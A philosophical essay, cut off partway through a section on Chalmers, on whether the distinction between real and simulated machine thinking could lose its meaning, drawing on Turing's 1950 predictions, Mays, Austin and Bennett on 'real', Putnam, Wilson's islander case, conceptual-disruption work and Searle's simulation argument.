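# Whether the distinction between real and simulated thinking can lose its meaning

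## Turing's prediction and the question it raises

People distinguish real from simulated thinking when they grant that a machine gives the answers a thinking person would give but deny that it thinks. Thinking here means reasoning, judging, understanding and solving problems, as opposed to feeling. A simulation reproduces chosen features of another process. Calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it is also a real case of what it simulates. People who say that a machine *only* simulates thinking are also claiming that it doesn't really think.

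A distinction of this kind can stop making sense. In a short piece from 2011, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport points to a newspaper advertisement for a "computer" from 1892, when computers were people. Someone then could have complained that a calculating machine merely simulated a computer, but nobody could make that complaint now. The objection that a machine only simulates thinking could lose its meaning in the same way, without anyone refuting it. People could still argue about how well a machine reasons, how it does so and whether to trust it, but they would no longer argue about whether its reasoning was real. It is much less clear whether they would have discovered something, decided something, or just stopped noticing a difference that was there all along.

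### The argument of 1950

The idea that the distinction between real and simulated thinking might lose its meaning goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. He opens *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" and rejects the obvious way of answering it, which is to define "machine" and "think" by their normal use. If normal use fixed the meaning, he argues, the way to answer the question would be a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll, which he considers absurd.

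Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, sets this out as a reduction to absurdity. If dictionary definitions were needed to answer whether machines can think, a survey should be able to answer it, because such definitions report normal use and surveys measure normal use. But a survey should not decide the question, so answering it does not require dictionary definitions. Turing hardly defends the premise that a survey should not decide, but Miłkowski suggests defending it on the grounds that people's talking in a certain way does not show that they are right to. For example, people say that the sun sets without believing that it goes round the Earth.

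Turing replaces the question with a game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper a man takes the woman's part, and this contest between a machine and a human is roughly what people now call the Turing test. Typing hides the players' looks and voices, but the interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem, and the sum 34957 plus 70764. The answer to the sum comes after thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred.

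Turing admits that the game puts machines at a disadvantage. A machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" and still lose, because its way of doing it was nothing like a man's. Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to the paper, concludes that Turing cannot have meant the game as a definition of thinking. Winning is at most a sufficient sign of it. The word "ought" also implies that a process could deserve to be called thinking before anyone was willing to call it that.

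### Two predictions

Turing returns to the original question in the sixth section. He says he cannot abandon it altogether, because opinions will differ on whether the game is a fair substitute. He then states two beliefs. The first is that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ will play the game so well that an average interrogator will have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

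Turing's other prediction is about people. He considers the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he expects "the use of words and general educated opinion" to change so much by the end of the century that a person could talk of thinking machines "without expecting to be contradicted".

Either belief could have come true without the other. Machines might win the game while educated people still called it a trick, or people might start talking about thinking machines before any machine won, much as they talk about smartphones without supposing that the phones are smart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the empirical question of whether computers reach Turing's score from the conceptual question of whether a computer that reached it would have some degree of thought. The forecast about people doesn't settle either question.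 It concerns whether they will credit machines with thought, which they might do too early or too late.

Turing may have expected public perception of machines to shift at the same time as they passed his test. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, suggests that Turing chose average interrogators rather than experts on machines so that passing the test would also mark this shift. This is an inference about Turing's motives. Machines can now pass the test, as Gonçalves notes, but educated opinion about them is still divided.

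Turing's remark that the question is meaningless has caused more trouble, since he then spends the longest section of the paper on that question. Gonçalves replies that Turing never addresses it directly, but uses the game to answer nine objections to machine thought. That still leaves open what Turing meant by "meaningless". Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, proposes that in 1950 "machines can think" was close to a contradiction in terms, because dictionaries defined machines partly by their lack of intelligence. Miłkowski thinks that Turing found the word "thinking" too ambiguous to work with. On Rapaport's reading, a change in usage could remove the contradiction, but that would only make the question a real one, to which the answer might still be no. On Miłkowski's, a more precise use of "thinking" might be enough to produce an answer, though perhaps to a slightly different question.

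### What kind of claim the prediction is

On the plainest reading, Turing was forecasting a change in vocabulary. Rapaport expects the meaning of "think" to broaden as the meanings of "fly" and "computer" did. People first used "fly" for birds and later for aeroplanes too. Turing used "computer" only of people in 1936, but by 1950 he had to write "human computer" to distinguish the person from the machine. Floyd (2022), in *Revisiting the Turing Test*, takes the game to be a social experiment in how "phraseology", the way people talk to one another, evolves in the presence of machines. However, a forecast like this can come true for poor reasons. Rapaport allows that people may simply get used to treating machines as intelligent and stop caring whether they are.

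But Turing also predicted a change in educated opinion, and opinion can change because people learn something. Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, reads him this way. Here think-1 is whatever goes on in people, and think-2 is whatever a conversing machine would have. Nobody in 1950 knew what think-1 was, so nobody knew how far think-2 would differ from it, and it was not nonsense to say that the word "thinking" correctly applies to both. On this account, an empirical hypothesis that such machines will exist justifies the wider use.

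In his 1950 paper, Turing attributes much of the resistance to thinking machines to bad induction. People have seen thousands of machines, all of them limited, and conclude that machines must be limited, much as English children may decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also recalls the scriptural arguments against Copernicus, which look futile now but made a different impression before the astronomy was known. Gonçalves (2024) makes a similar comparison in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, writing that Turing wanted to detach "thinking" from the human species, as "universe" was once detached from the Earth.

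Miłkowski sees something closer to a proposal. He classes the paper as conceptual engineering, the deliberate assessment and revision of concepts, and holds that Turing was partly replacing a loose notion of thinking with a sharper notion of intelligence. Turing had done something similar when he gave the informal idea of computability an exact mathematical definition. In 1950 he had no such definition and instead offered a scenario that leads readers to imagine a machine conversing well, which weakens their conviction that thought cannot be mechanical. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, whom Copeland quotes, remembered the paper more as "propaganda" than as penetrating philosophy. The standard complaint against such revisions is that they change the subject. Miłkowski answers that a topic can stay the same while people replace the concepts they apply to it.

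Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, doubts that Turing hoped or aimed to alter ordinary usage. Turing often mocked the public's attitude to machines, and in a 1952 broadcast he imagined a listener who grants that a machine could do everything described but still won't call it thinking. Proudfoot's own reading starts from a remark Turing made in 1948 about the observer's part in judgements of intelligence. On this reading, a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. A machine that did so in 1960 would therefore have been thinking then, whatever society said.

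Proudfoot's evidence counts against the view that Turing was campaigning to change the language. It is much weaker evidence against the view that he was forecasting a change, and what he wrote was a forecast. Of the two forecasts, the one about learning is more consistent with the rest of the paper, because the other is hard to reconcile with the passage about the poll. If usage could not answer the question in 1950, a change in usage could not answer it by 2000, though new knowledge might. Miłkowski's account fits the game better than it fits the prediction.

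What would count as success depends on how we read Turing's prediction. If it is a forecast about how people will use words, counting phrases in newspapers could confirm it. If it is a forecast that people will learn something, what they come to believe must also be true. If it is a proposal, it is neither true nor false, only more or less worth adopting.

### Mays's objection

Wolfe Mays, a philosopher who was at Manchester University with Turing and had helped to build a logic machine there, replied within two years. In *Can Machines Think?*, Mays (1952) does not dispute the forecast about usage but denies that it matters. He argues that there would be nothing to discuss if the only issue were Turing's private use of the phrase, or "the state of the English language in A.D. 2000". He wants an answer to the question people ask now, with the words they have now. Mays grants that the difficulty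 vanishes on Turing's terms, but only because "thinking" has by then lost nearly all connection with its normal meaning.

This is right as far as it goes. If everyone began to call brass "gold", the sentence "brass is gold" would become true, but the brass itself would not change.

Mays's next step is weaker. He consults the Oxford English Dictionary to establish what the words mean, remarking that he is unable to carry out a Gallup survey, and finds a sense of "machine" that contrasts it with beings having life, consciousness and will. But a dictionary, like a survey, reports how people use words. If English usage in 2000 cannot settle whether machines think, usage in 1950 cannot either, so a critic of Turing needs an argument that does not depend on usage.

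Mays argues that a device might reproduce everything people outwardly do without duplicating what goes on inside them. He would rather call such devices "robots" than stretch the word "thinking" to cover them. Turing had imagined a machine that writes a sonnet and then defends its choice of words under questioning. For Mays, this performance doesn't show that thoughts and feelings produced it, since a bank of relays or monkeys at typewriters might have done so. Turing had warned that anyone who argues this way will end in solipsism, unable to be sure of any mind but their own. Mays answers that people can know their own minds directly and other people's indirectly, which seems correct, but it leaves open what indirect evidence could ever count as evidence that a machine thinks.

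### What might be missing inside

The "internal activities" that Mays has in mind could be several different things, and a machine might have some of them and lack others.

One is the right functional organisation, meaning the pattern of causes and effects among a system's inputs, inner states and outputs, whatever the system is made of. Turing's example is a device with a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it with a lever, and a lamp that lights in one of the wheel's three positions. Two tables describe the device completely, one listing the wheel's next position for each present position and lever setting, and the other listing the lamp's state for each position. Anything that follows these tables has the same organisation, whether it is built from brass or valves. Turing makes the same point about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century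 design for an entirely mechanical computer. Because the engine needed no electricity, Turing concludes that brains and modern computers are only superficially alike in being electrical, and that we should look instead for "mathematical analogies of function".

Similar behaviour does not guarantee similar organisation. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described a machine that looks up each reply in a huge table of prepared responses. It would do well in Turing's imitation game, but hardly anyone would say that it thinks. Copeland replies that no real machine could store such a table and search it in reasonable time, so the game may still be a reliable test in practice. In defending the test this way, he also concedes that how a machine produces its answers matters.

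Another candidate is intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief can be about Vienna. When Turing's sonnet-writing machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, its words may be about winter, or they may only seem so to the reader. Turing touches on this when he considers a machine solving the equation x² − 40x − 11 = 0. He finds it tempting to call the equation the subject matter of the machine's operations, and adds that the phrase does seem to mean something, "at least to the people who deal with it". He does not discuss whether it means anything apart from those people.

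Consciousness is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt, and Mays agrees that in human beings thinking is closely connected with feeling and will. Turing grants that consciousness is mysterious but doubts that anyone has to solve the mystery before deciding whether machines think. Using separate words for thinking and consciousness doesn't settle who is right, but it does mean that anyone who says a machine cannot reason because it feels nothing has to argue for that claim.

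None of them had seen a machine that could keep up a conversation. Most machines that can do so today are language models, AI systems that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They write by making such predictions repeatedly. A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Rapaport compares saying that these systems are only predicting words to saying that a man writing an essay is firing neurons, which is true but leaves out that he is also writing an essay.

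## What would count as a change in the concept of thinking

Several changes could make Turing's prediction about usage come true, and some of them would leave the concept of thinking unchanged.

A concept, as used here, is what people share when they disagree about a subject, and a conception is one account of that subject. Someone who takes thinking to be problem-solving and someone who takes it to be a kind of experience have different conceptions, but they disagree only if they share a concept. A conceptual change is a change in what a word means or in the rules for applying it, not just in what people believe about the things it names.

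### Four ways the contrast could lapse

The most obvious possibility is that "thinking" comes to cover machines. Its extension, the set of things the word correctly applies to, might grow, as that of "fly" did, or people might discover that it had included machines all along. Either way, some contrast between real and simulated thinking would remain. A schoolchild who recites a proof by heart would still be imitating reasoning, and so would a machine that looks up every reply in a table. People would only have to give up the objection that a thing merely simulates thinking *because* it is a machine.

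There might also eventually be no examples of simulated thinking, in the dismissive sense of something that passes for thinking but isn't. Suppose that only Shannon and McCarthy's look-up table, which is too large to build, could converse well without thinking. Then every machine that converses well also thinks, and none is the mere simulation that critics describe. But this would be a fact about what engineers can build, and the concept of thinking need not have changed.

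The word "thinking" might instead split into several related senses, which linguists call polysemy. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, discuss the example of "mother". People could once assume that the woman who produced the ovum also carried the foetus and normally raised the child. Now three women can share these roles, and it is fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother. "Thinking" might go the same way, with one sense for solving problems by inference and another for conscious deliberation. The question "Is it really thinking?" would then have no single meaning, but questions about each sense would still have answers, just as a laboratory can establish who produced the ovum. People might care about one of those answers as much as they cared about the original question.

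Splits like this may be more common than they seem. In *One Word, Many Concepts*, Pietroski (2023) points out that "book" can mean either a text or a physical copy of it. He takes such words as evidence against the idea that a word's meaning fixes a single extension, the set of things the word applies to. If that is right, "thinking" may never have had a single extension that could come to include machines.

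Finally, people might stop needing the contrast between real and simulated thinking. How people classify things depends on what they are doing. Shapiro and Roberts note that cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. Someone who wants a tax return checked may not care whether the checking involved real thinking, as long as it is right. If nearly all dealings with machines were like that, the contrast would fall out of use. People would still be able to understand it, and a judge or philosopher who needed it could start using it again.

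Of these four, only the splitting of the word must involve a conceptual change. Any of them could make the phrase "merely simulated thinking" rarer in newspapers, so we could not tell which had happened by counting how often the phrase appears.

### What the word "real" excludes

Whether it would still mean anything to call a machine's thinking real if nobody could point to a fake any more depends on how we use the word "real". In *Sense and Sensibilia*, the philosopher J. L. Austin argues that calling something "a real duck" differs from calling it "a duck" only in excluding ways it might fail to be a real duck, such as being a decoy or a toy. He infers that he can't tell how to take the claim until he knows which of these possibilities the speaker wants to exclude, and that there is no general test for telling the real from the unreal.

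On Austin's account, anyone who says that a program doesn't really reason has to explain in what way its reasoning isn't real. Perhaps a hidden person types the replies, or the program retrieves stored answers, or it works things out but experiences nothing. Each of these charges needs different evidence. If critics ran out of specific charges, then on this account calling reasoning "real" would no longer distinguish it from anything.

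Bennett (1966), in *‘Real’*, replies that Austin has muddled several uses of the word, and distinguishes four. The first expresses approval. A man in an advertisement who sips his coffee and says "that's real coffee!" implies that other brands are bad coffee, not that they are some other drink. The second intensifies, as in "a real shame". The third, which Bennett calls "stressed classification", is for when the speaker thinks that people often misapply a word. A restaurant that advertises real maple syrup implies that its competitors serve something else. The fourth prevents a misunderstanding. People can properly say "It's a dog" of a marble statue if the only question is which animal it represents, so saying "a real dog" makes it clear that the speaker doesn't mean a statue.

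Bennett argues that when people use "real" to correct a misclassification or to rule out a statue, the test for a real dog is the same as the test for a dog. The alternative the speaker wants to exclude explains why the word is worth using, but doesn't affect whether the statement is true. Bennett thinks Austin confused the reason for using the word with what makes the statement true.

Bennett seems right about this. If nobody could name a way of merely seeming to think, adding "really" to "it thinks" would become pointless. But that alone would not mean that any machine thinks, and the question "Does it think?" would be as hard to answer as before.

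Bennett's distinctions also help clarify what people say about machines. "That isn't real reasoning" may only mean that the reasoning is bad, in which case the machine does reason. A list of the machine's blunders supports that complaint. It supports the stronger complaint, that the machine doesn't reason at all, only if the blunders are very bad, since Bennett allows that the faults that make something a bad example of its kind can, if severe enough, exclude it from that kind. Someone who says that a chess program is "thinking about its move" may be speaking figuratively, as people do when they call a marble dog a dog. If they add "but not really thinking", they are explaining the figure of speech and may not be reporting any discovery about the program.

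Among the reasons a thing might not be a real duck, Austin includes its being a goose that closely resembles one. But Bennett has found nobody who would naturally say "It's not a real duck" in that case, though many might say "It's not *really* a duck". A goose doesn't represent a duck, and nobody is passing it off as one. A machine could similarly do something that resembles thinking, but isn't thinking, without simulating anything. Language models are hard to classify. Developers train them to reproduce the kind of text that people write, which makes them seem like decoy ducks, but the process that produces the text may be more like the goose.

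The adjective in "simulated thinking" doesn't settle whether it is a kind of thinking, either. A stuffed elephant is not an elephant, as Bennett says, but a stuffed leg of lamb is a leg of lamb. "Simulated thinking" could follow either pattern, depending on what thinking is.

### Changed beliefs or a changed concept

Suppose everyone begins to say that machines think. One can find out whether the concept has changed by asking whether they are contradicting the people who said in 1950 that no machine could think.

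With some words there would be no contradiction. Sawyer uses the example of "meat", assuming it once meant food in general and now means animal flesh. Someone who says today that bread isn't meat is not correcting a speaker of that older English who said it was, because they are talking about different things. "Gold" seems to work differently. Collins (2011) argues that if John Locke had pointed to a deposit of platinum in 1650 and called it gold, we would say he was wrong, which means we take his word to have had the same meaning as ours.

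Collins turns this into a rule of thumb. If well-informed people take an old statement at face value, we should presume that its words have kept their meaning. The presumption can fail, as when an American and an English reader take each other's remarks about robins at face value although they are talking about different birds.

Hilary Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) explains how a word can keep referring to the same things while people change nearly all their beliefs about them. On his account, a word such as "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the things people normally apply it to, even if they don't know what that nature is. Chemists once believed that only gold dissolved in the acid mixture aqua regia. They now define gold by its atomic number, but on Putnam's account they are still talking about the same metal.

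If "thinking" works like this, the word already refers to whatever underlies human reasoning and judgement, and a machine either has that or lacks it. Future changes in how English speakers use the word would matter very little, because everyone could be mistaken in calling machines thinkers or in refusing to. This application of Putnam's later theory treats whether a machine thinks as a matter of fact, whereas in 1964 he had argued that whether to count a robot as conscious calls for a decision.

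It is not clear, however, that "thinking" works like "gold". Shapiro and Roberts ask how anyone could tell that a word is meant to name a natural kind, and whose intention would count. Everything that clearly thought in 1950 had a certain functional organisation, a living brain and conscious experience. Even if "thinking" does name a kind, we could learn a great deal about all three by studying these thinkers and still not know which one the word refers to. Putnam admits that which properties are important depends on people's interests, but he holds that a substance's composition and structure are normally the important ones. That may be a sensible rule for liquids and metals, but whether it matters what a thinker is made of is part of the dispute about thinking.

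### The islanders and the aeroplane

In 1982 the philosopher Mark Wilson described a case, retold by Collins, in which neither past usage nor the nature of things seems to settle what a word referred to. The people of an isolated island use the word "bird" for the birds around them. They have never seen a flying machine, and when a B-52 bomber lands there, they say that a silver bird has fallen from the sky. They examine it and find that it isn't alive and that somebody made it, but they go on calling it a bird and start calling terns and ibises "feathered birds".

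Wilson then supposes that the bomber had crashed unseen in the jungle and the islanders had found the wreck. They would have called it a great silver house. When they learned that such things can fly, they would have begun to distinguish flying houses from earthbound ones, and would never have called an aeroplane a bird.

The islanders' speech, minds and surroundings are the same in both versions until the bomber arrives, so it is hard to say what "bird" meant the day before. Perhaps it meant feathered creatures, and its meaning widened when the bomber landed. Perhaps it meant anything that flies, and its meaning would have narrowed if they had found the wreck. Or perhaps the word neither included nor excluded aircraft until the islanders met one and had to choose. Wilson's own solution is close to the third view.

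The islanders would reject all three descriptions. However they encounter the bomber, they believe they are using "bird" as they always have.

Jackman (1999) explains in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* why it would seem so to them. In his version, the islanders have a word "ave" and believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things, both of which are true on their island. An islander, Edwin, first sees aeroplanes high in the sky and takes them for aves because they fly. By the time he sees one land, he is so used to this classification that he concludes that some aves aren't alive. If he had first seen a plane on the ground, he would have classed it as a lifeless object and concluded when it took off that some things other than aves can fly. Either way, he thinks he has learned something about aves.

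English speakers in 1950 were in a similar position. All the thinkers they had met were alive, and they had met nothing else that could hold a conversation. They would have to give up one of these generalisations if they met a machine that could converse. Someone who first meets a language model by asking it for advice may class it as a thinker and decide that thinkers needn't be alive. Someone who first learns that it works by predicting text may class it as a text predictor and decide that giving good advice doesn't require thought. Both could sincerely say that they had only applied the old concept to a new case. Whether the order of people's encounters with AI affects how they classify it is an empirical question, but Wilson's example shows that their sincerity wouldn't show who was right. This weakens Collins's rule of thumb, because the islanders would take their ancestors' statements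 at face value in either case.

Something similar has happened with actual words. Chinese speakers originally applied their word for jade only to the mineral nephrite. In the eighteenth century they came across jadeite and called it jade too. About a hundred years later mineralogists discovered that the two were different minerals, but the word continued to cover both. Europeans, by contrast, had no habit of calling platinum "gold" by the time chemists knew that the two were different elements, so the word never came to include platinum. Collins suggests that if people had found platinum a century earlier, "gold" might have developed as "jade" did, and nobody would think its meaning had changed.

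Jackman and Collins both respond that later use helps to determine earlier meaning. On their view, aeroplanes were in the extension of "bird" all along if the islanders end up calling them birds, and never were if the islanders end up calling them houses. Most people first object that what someone meant on Monday can't depend on what happens on Tuesday. Jackman replies that nothing here acts backwards in time. Someone who said in 1995 that Clinton would be re-elected in 1996 spoke truly, and the truth of the remark depended on the election, but the election caused nothing in 1995. This answers the charge of backwards causation, but it is easier to accept that the future can make a prediction true than that it can determine which statement somebody made. The view that "bird" was indefinite avoids this problem but implies that the islanders are wrong about their own word.

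Jackman limits what later speakers can do with a word without changing its meaning. A way of resolving a conflict among people's beliefs passes his test if it preserves enough of their firmly established beliefs and applications, and no rival preserves significantly more. Several resolutions may pass, and choosing any of them only makes the old meaning more definite. The meaning changes if speakers settle on a use that did not pass. People can adopt this test without accepting that the future determines past meaning, since it only requires comparing the new use with what was established before.

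The test seems to allow a use of "thinking" that includes machines able to reason about almost anything, and also one that excludes everything without experiences. Either use keeps much of what people believed about thinking in 1950. Counting every thermostat as thinking would keep much less, and would change the word's meaning. If so, Mays was too quick to conclude that applying "thinking" to machines would remove nearly all connection with its normal meaning.

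### From single words to networks of concepts

Some philosophers doubt that there is always a fact about whether a word has kept its meaning. Friedrich Waismann held that most words for things in the world have what he called open texture: their established use, together with the facts, leaves it open whether they apply to some possible new cases. For example, nothing people have said about cats so far determines whether a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or revived after death, would still be a cat. Waismann also asked whether the word "time" changed its meaning when people first learned to measure time, and answered that "meaning" is too blurred an expression to settle the question. Shapiro and Roberts remark that a blurred distinction is still a distinction. If Sawyer's assumption is right, "meat" has clearly changed, but "thinking" may never become such a clear case.

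When a new technology unsettles a distinction such as the one between person and object, it is hard to say whether the concepts have changed or only how people apply them. Löhr (2023), in *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?*, recommends looking instead at the network the concepts belong to, and in particular at which inferences people draw from one concept to another. A change in these inferences can disrupt society whether or not any single concept has changed, and researchers can study it without first deciding what makes a concept the same concept.

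The concept of death is a helpful example. Mechanical ventilators made it possible to keep a patient's heart beating after all brain activity had stopped. People can argue about whether doctors who declared such patients dead changed the concept or understood it better, but the change in inferences is much easier to establish. A beating heart no longer showed that a patient was alive, and surgeons could remove organs from a body whose heart was still beating.

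A weakness of Löhr's proposal is that people also draw new inferences when they merely learn something new, as when they learn that a mushroom is poisonous and stop eating it. The proposal is therefore not a test for conceptual change in the strict sense. It replaces the question of whether a concept has changed with one that is easier to answer and may matter more in practice.

*Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster et al., 2023) distinguishes three kinds of trouble that a technology can cause in such a network, including conceptual gaps and conceptual overlaps. In a conceptual gap, people have no suitable concept for the new thing. If a language model does more than calculate but does not quite think, they may need a new word for what it does. In a conceptual overlap, more than one existing concept seems to fit, and people are unsure which to use. "Reasoning" and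 "imitating reasoning" might both seem to describe a model that solves a new problem in the style of a textbook. The paper acknowledges that what looks like a gap to one person may look like an overlap to another.

The remaining kind, conceptual misalignment, is harder to notice because an existing concept seems to fit and people use it easily, even though using it conflicts with values they would hold on reflection. One example in the paper is the worry that people will naturally extend moral concern to humanlike robots, although this may have bad consequences for other concepts and values. "Judgement" could cause similar trouble. If an official says that the system judged an application to be weak, the sentence sounds normal, but it may hide that no human has taken responsibility for the decision.

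Hopster and his co-authors call a conceptual change "loud" when a disruption prompts it and "silent" when it happens without one. For example, people began to speak of "digital well-being" and "genetic privacy" without much sense that well-being or privacy had become problematic, though the new uses may have altered the old concepts. The argument about whether machines think has been loud since 1950. The phrase "reasoning model" may be an example of silent change, since a person can use it every day as the name of a type of product without deciding that machines reason.

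Disrupting a concept does not always change it. People may defend the old concept, or keep it but disagree about conceptions of it. A technology may also disrupt one community's concepts but not another's. For example, a robot poses little threat to the distinction between animate and inanimate things in a community that already credits artefacts with agency. The contrast between real and simulated thinking could therefore lose its meaning in some communities and persist in others.

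### A checklist for "thinking"

Applying Löhr's proposal to thinking means looking at what people infer from the fact that someone has thought something through. They commonly infer that the person understands it, is responsible for the conclusion, and has moral standing, meaning that others must take the person's interests into account. If people came to agree that a certain machine thinks, they might keep each of these inferences, drop it, or base it on something other than thinking.

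| Inference from "it thinks" | Kept | Dropped | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| It understands | People who accept that it reasoned its way through a contract also accept that it understood the contract. | They say that it reasoned correctly and understood nothing, and hear no contradiction. | They credit it with understanding only if it can also handle contracts unlike any it has met. |
| It is responsible | They blame the machine itself for a careless judgement. | They call the judgement careless but see nobody to blame. | They blame the person or company that relied on it. |
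| It has moral standing | They think that deleting it needs a justification. | They accept that it thinks and see no reason to consider its interests. | They ask whether it can feel, and decide on that basis. |

If people called machines thinkers but dropped all three inferences, Mays's complaint would be largely justified, because the word would have lost most of what made it matter. Basing moral standing on feeling instead of thinking would be a much smaller change, and perhaps no change at all. Sentient animals are the usual examples of beings that have moral standing without being responsible for what they do, and people who object to cruelty to animals do not normally ask first how well the animals reason. As long as all known thinkers could also feel, nobody had to say which of the two gave them moral standing.

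The same approach works for the phrase "it only simulates thinking". People now use it to suggest that a machine will fail on unfamiliar problems, that nobody should rely on its judgement, or that it feels nothing. They could make and test each of these claims separately. The distinction will have lost its meaning when people make those claims directly and see no point in adding that the thinking isn't real.

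## When a simulation of something is also an instance of it

The best-known argument for distinguishing real from simulated thinking comes from the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to get anyone wet, or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything, and thought that people who do expect this confuse simulation with duplication.

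The usual reply is that some simulations also duplicate what they simulate. A machine that takes 17 and 24 and works out 408 has multiplied them, and 408 is a real answer. The machine can multiply without using the steps a person would use. Someone with a pencil might add 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 (340 + 68), while a computer working in binary might add 17 × 16 and 17 × 8 (272 + 136).

A simulated storm isn't an instance of a storm, meaning a real case of one, but simulated multiplication is an instance of multiplication. Searle himself grants that his desk adding machine can calculate, though he denies that the figures it prints mean anything to it. The multiplication reply therefore refutes only the claim that a simulation is *never* an instance. Neither example shows whether simulated thinking is an instance of thinking.

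The same process can also be an instance of one thing and a model of another. Suppose a programmer simulates a worried pupil working out 17 × 24 with a pencil. The simulation contains no pencil and nobody is worried, but it does work out 17 × 24. Similarly, a weather simulation produces a real forecast, although no rain falls inside the computer. Asking whether a simulation is real therefore makes little sense unless the question is about a particular feature of it.

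### Fakes, synthetic copies and origins

Jack Copeland distinguishes two senses of "simulation" in a passage quoted in Grinnell College's *Another Objection to the Turing Test* (2007). In the first sense, a simulation "lacks essential features" of what it simulates. In the second, it is exactly like the original except that someone produced it by non-standard means, perhaps in a laboratory. Artificial coal, for example, might share every characteristic of natural coal except its origin. Copeland objects that people who dismiss machine intelligence as a simulation assume, without argument, that it must lack something essential.

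The philosopher John Haugeland distinguished simulated diamonds from synthetic ones. A simulated diamond, such as a piece of cubic zirconia, looks like a diamond but is a different substance, while a synthetic diamond is a real diamond made in a factory. Artificial intelligence might likewise be synthetic intelligence, meaning real intelligence that was manufactured.

A jeweller can tell diamond from zirconia because chemists know what diamond is. No account of thinking is as well established, although Haugeland had one in mind. Wikipedia's *Chinese room* quotes him as saying that the goal of AI is "only the genuine article", and that this goal rests on the theory that people are, at root, computers. Someone who rejects that theory can agree with what he says about diamonds and still regard every supposed thinking machine as an imitation.

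Most machines are neither fakes nor perfect copies. A calculator differs from a person multiplying in speed, materials and often method, so it isn't "exactly like" the person in Copeland's sense. It still multiplies, because none of these differences matters to multiplying. Likewise, a machine could differ from human thinkers in many ways and still think, though even one difference would rule out thinking if it were essential.

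Vergauwen and González (2005) argue in *On the Verisimilitude of Artificial Intelligence* that the origin of intelligence is essential to it. They hold that Turing's test depends on separating the two, which is conceivable but impossible, like water that isn't H₂O. They use Stradivarius violins to illustrate that a convincing imitation need not duplicate what it imitates.

A perfect copy of a Stradivarius is a violin but not a Stradivarius, because that name refers to a maker. Daniel Dennett draws the same contrast with drinks. A chemically perfect imitation of Château Latour is a fake, but anyone can make real vodka. "Thinking" looks more like "violin" or "vodka". When we judge that a stranger has thought something through, we don't normally ask where her abilities came from. This habit is weak evidence, because everyone we have judged this way had much the same origin. But anyone who thinks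 origin is essential to thinking has to explain what it contributes beyond the way a thinker now works.

### Is a conversation with a chatbot simulated?

"Simulating" can also mean pretending. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (Denis, 2026) draws on the French philosopher Stéphane Chauvier's distinction between subjective and objective simulation. In subjective simulation, a person pretends, as when someone feigns illness or an actor plays a doctor. In objective simulation, a device reproduces selected properties of a process. A flight simulator is an example of the second kind, since nobody involved is pretending to fly in order to deceive anyone.

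An actor who plays a man drinking water usually drinks some, so pretending to do something doesn't rule out doing it. But a man who feigns an illness doesn't have it, and this may be why "simulated" so easily suggests that the real thing is absent. A language model hasn't decided to pretend to converse, so Denis takes the charge that it merely simulates conversation to be about objective simulation. To assess that charge, we need to know what a conversation consists of.

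Denis proposes several ingredients of a real conversation: the participants address each other, say things relevant to what came before, take up each other's contributions, build up a shared subject and can change its direction. Suppose a researcher puts a hypothesis to a chatbot. It raises an objection, she challenges the objection, and it reformulates its argument. By the end, the hypothesis may have changed. A book could also have changed her mind, but its text would have stayed the same whatever she said. Denis concludes that the conversation with the chatbot is real, just as a computer that plays chess really makes moves. He does not conclude that the chatbot is conscious or that it understands as a person does.

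Denis takes seriously the objection that a chatbot can't be responsible for what it says. The philosopher Robert Brandom describes assertion as taking on commitments, since a person who asserts something may have to justify it or admit a contradiction. A chatbot can produce an apology or a promise, but it isn't someone who can be held to it. Denis answers by separating mutual dependence from mutual responsibility. On his account, the conversation is real because the person's and the machine's contributions depend on each other, but it is asymmetrical because only the person bears responsibility for what she says.

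How convincing this is depends on whether such mutual dependence is enough for a conversation. A telephone menu also responds to its callers, and each response affects what they can say next. Denis could reply that the caller and the menu build up no shared subject. But "address" and "take up" normally describe things people do on purpose, and using them in a sense that covers chatbots largely decides the question. The opponents Denis criticizes for assuming that conversation requires consciousness and intention could respond that he assumes it doesn't.

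Even if he is right, little follows about thinking. A person who plays chess against a computer plays a real game, whether or not the computer understands chess. People could therefore stop speaking of "simulated conversation" and still have good reason to speak of simulated thought.

### Chalmers's criterion

The philosopher David Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, offers a more general way of sorting these cases. He starts from what he calls a system's causal topology, its functional organisation described finely enough to determine how the system behaves. For a brain, that probably means describing individual neurons, or something coarser.

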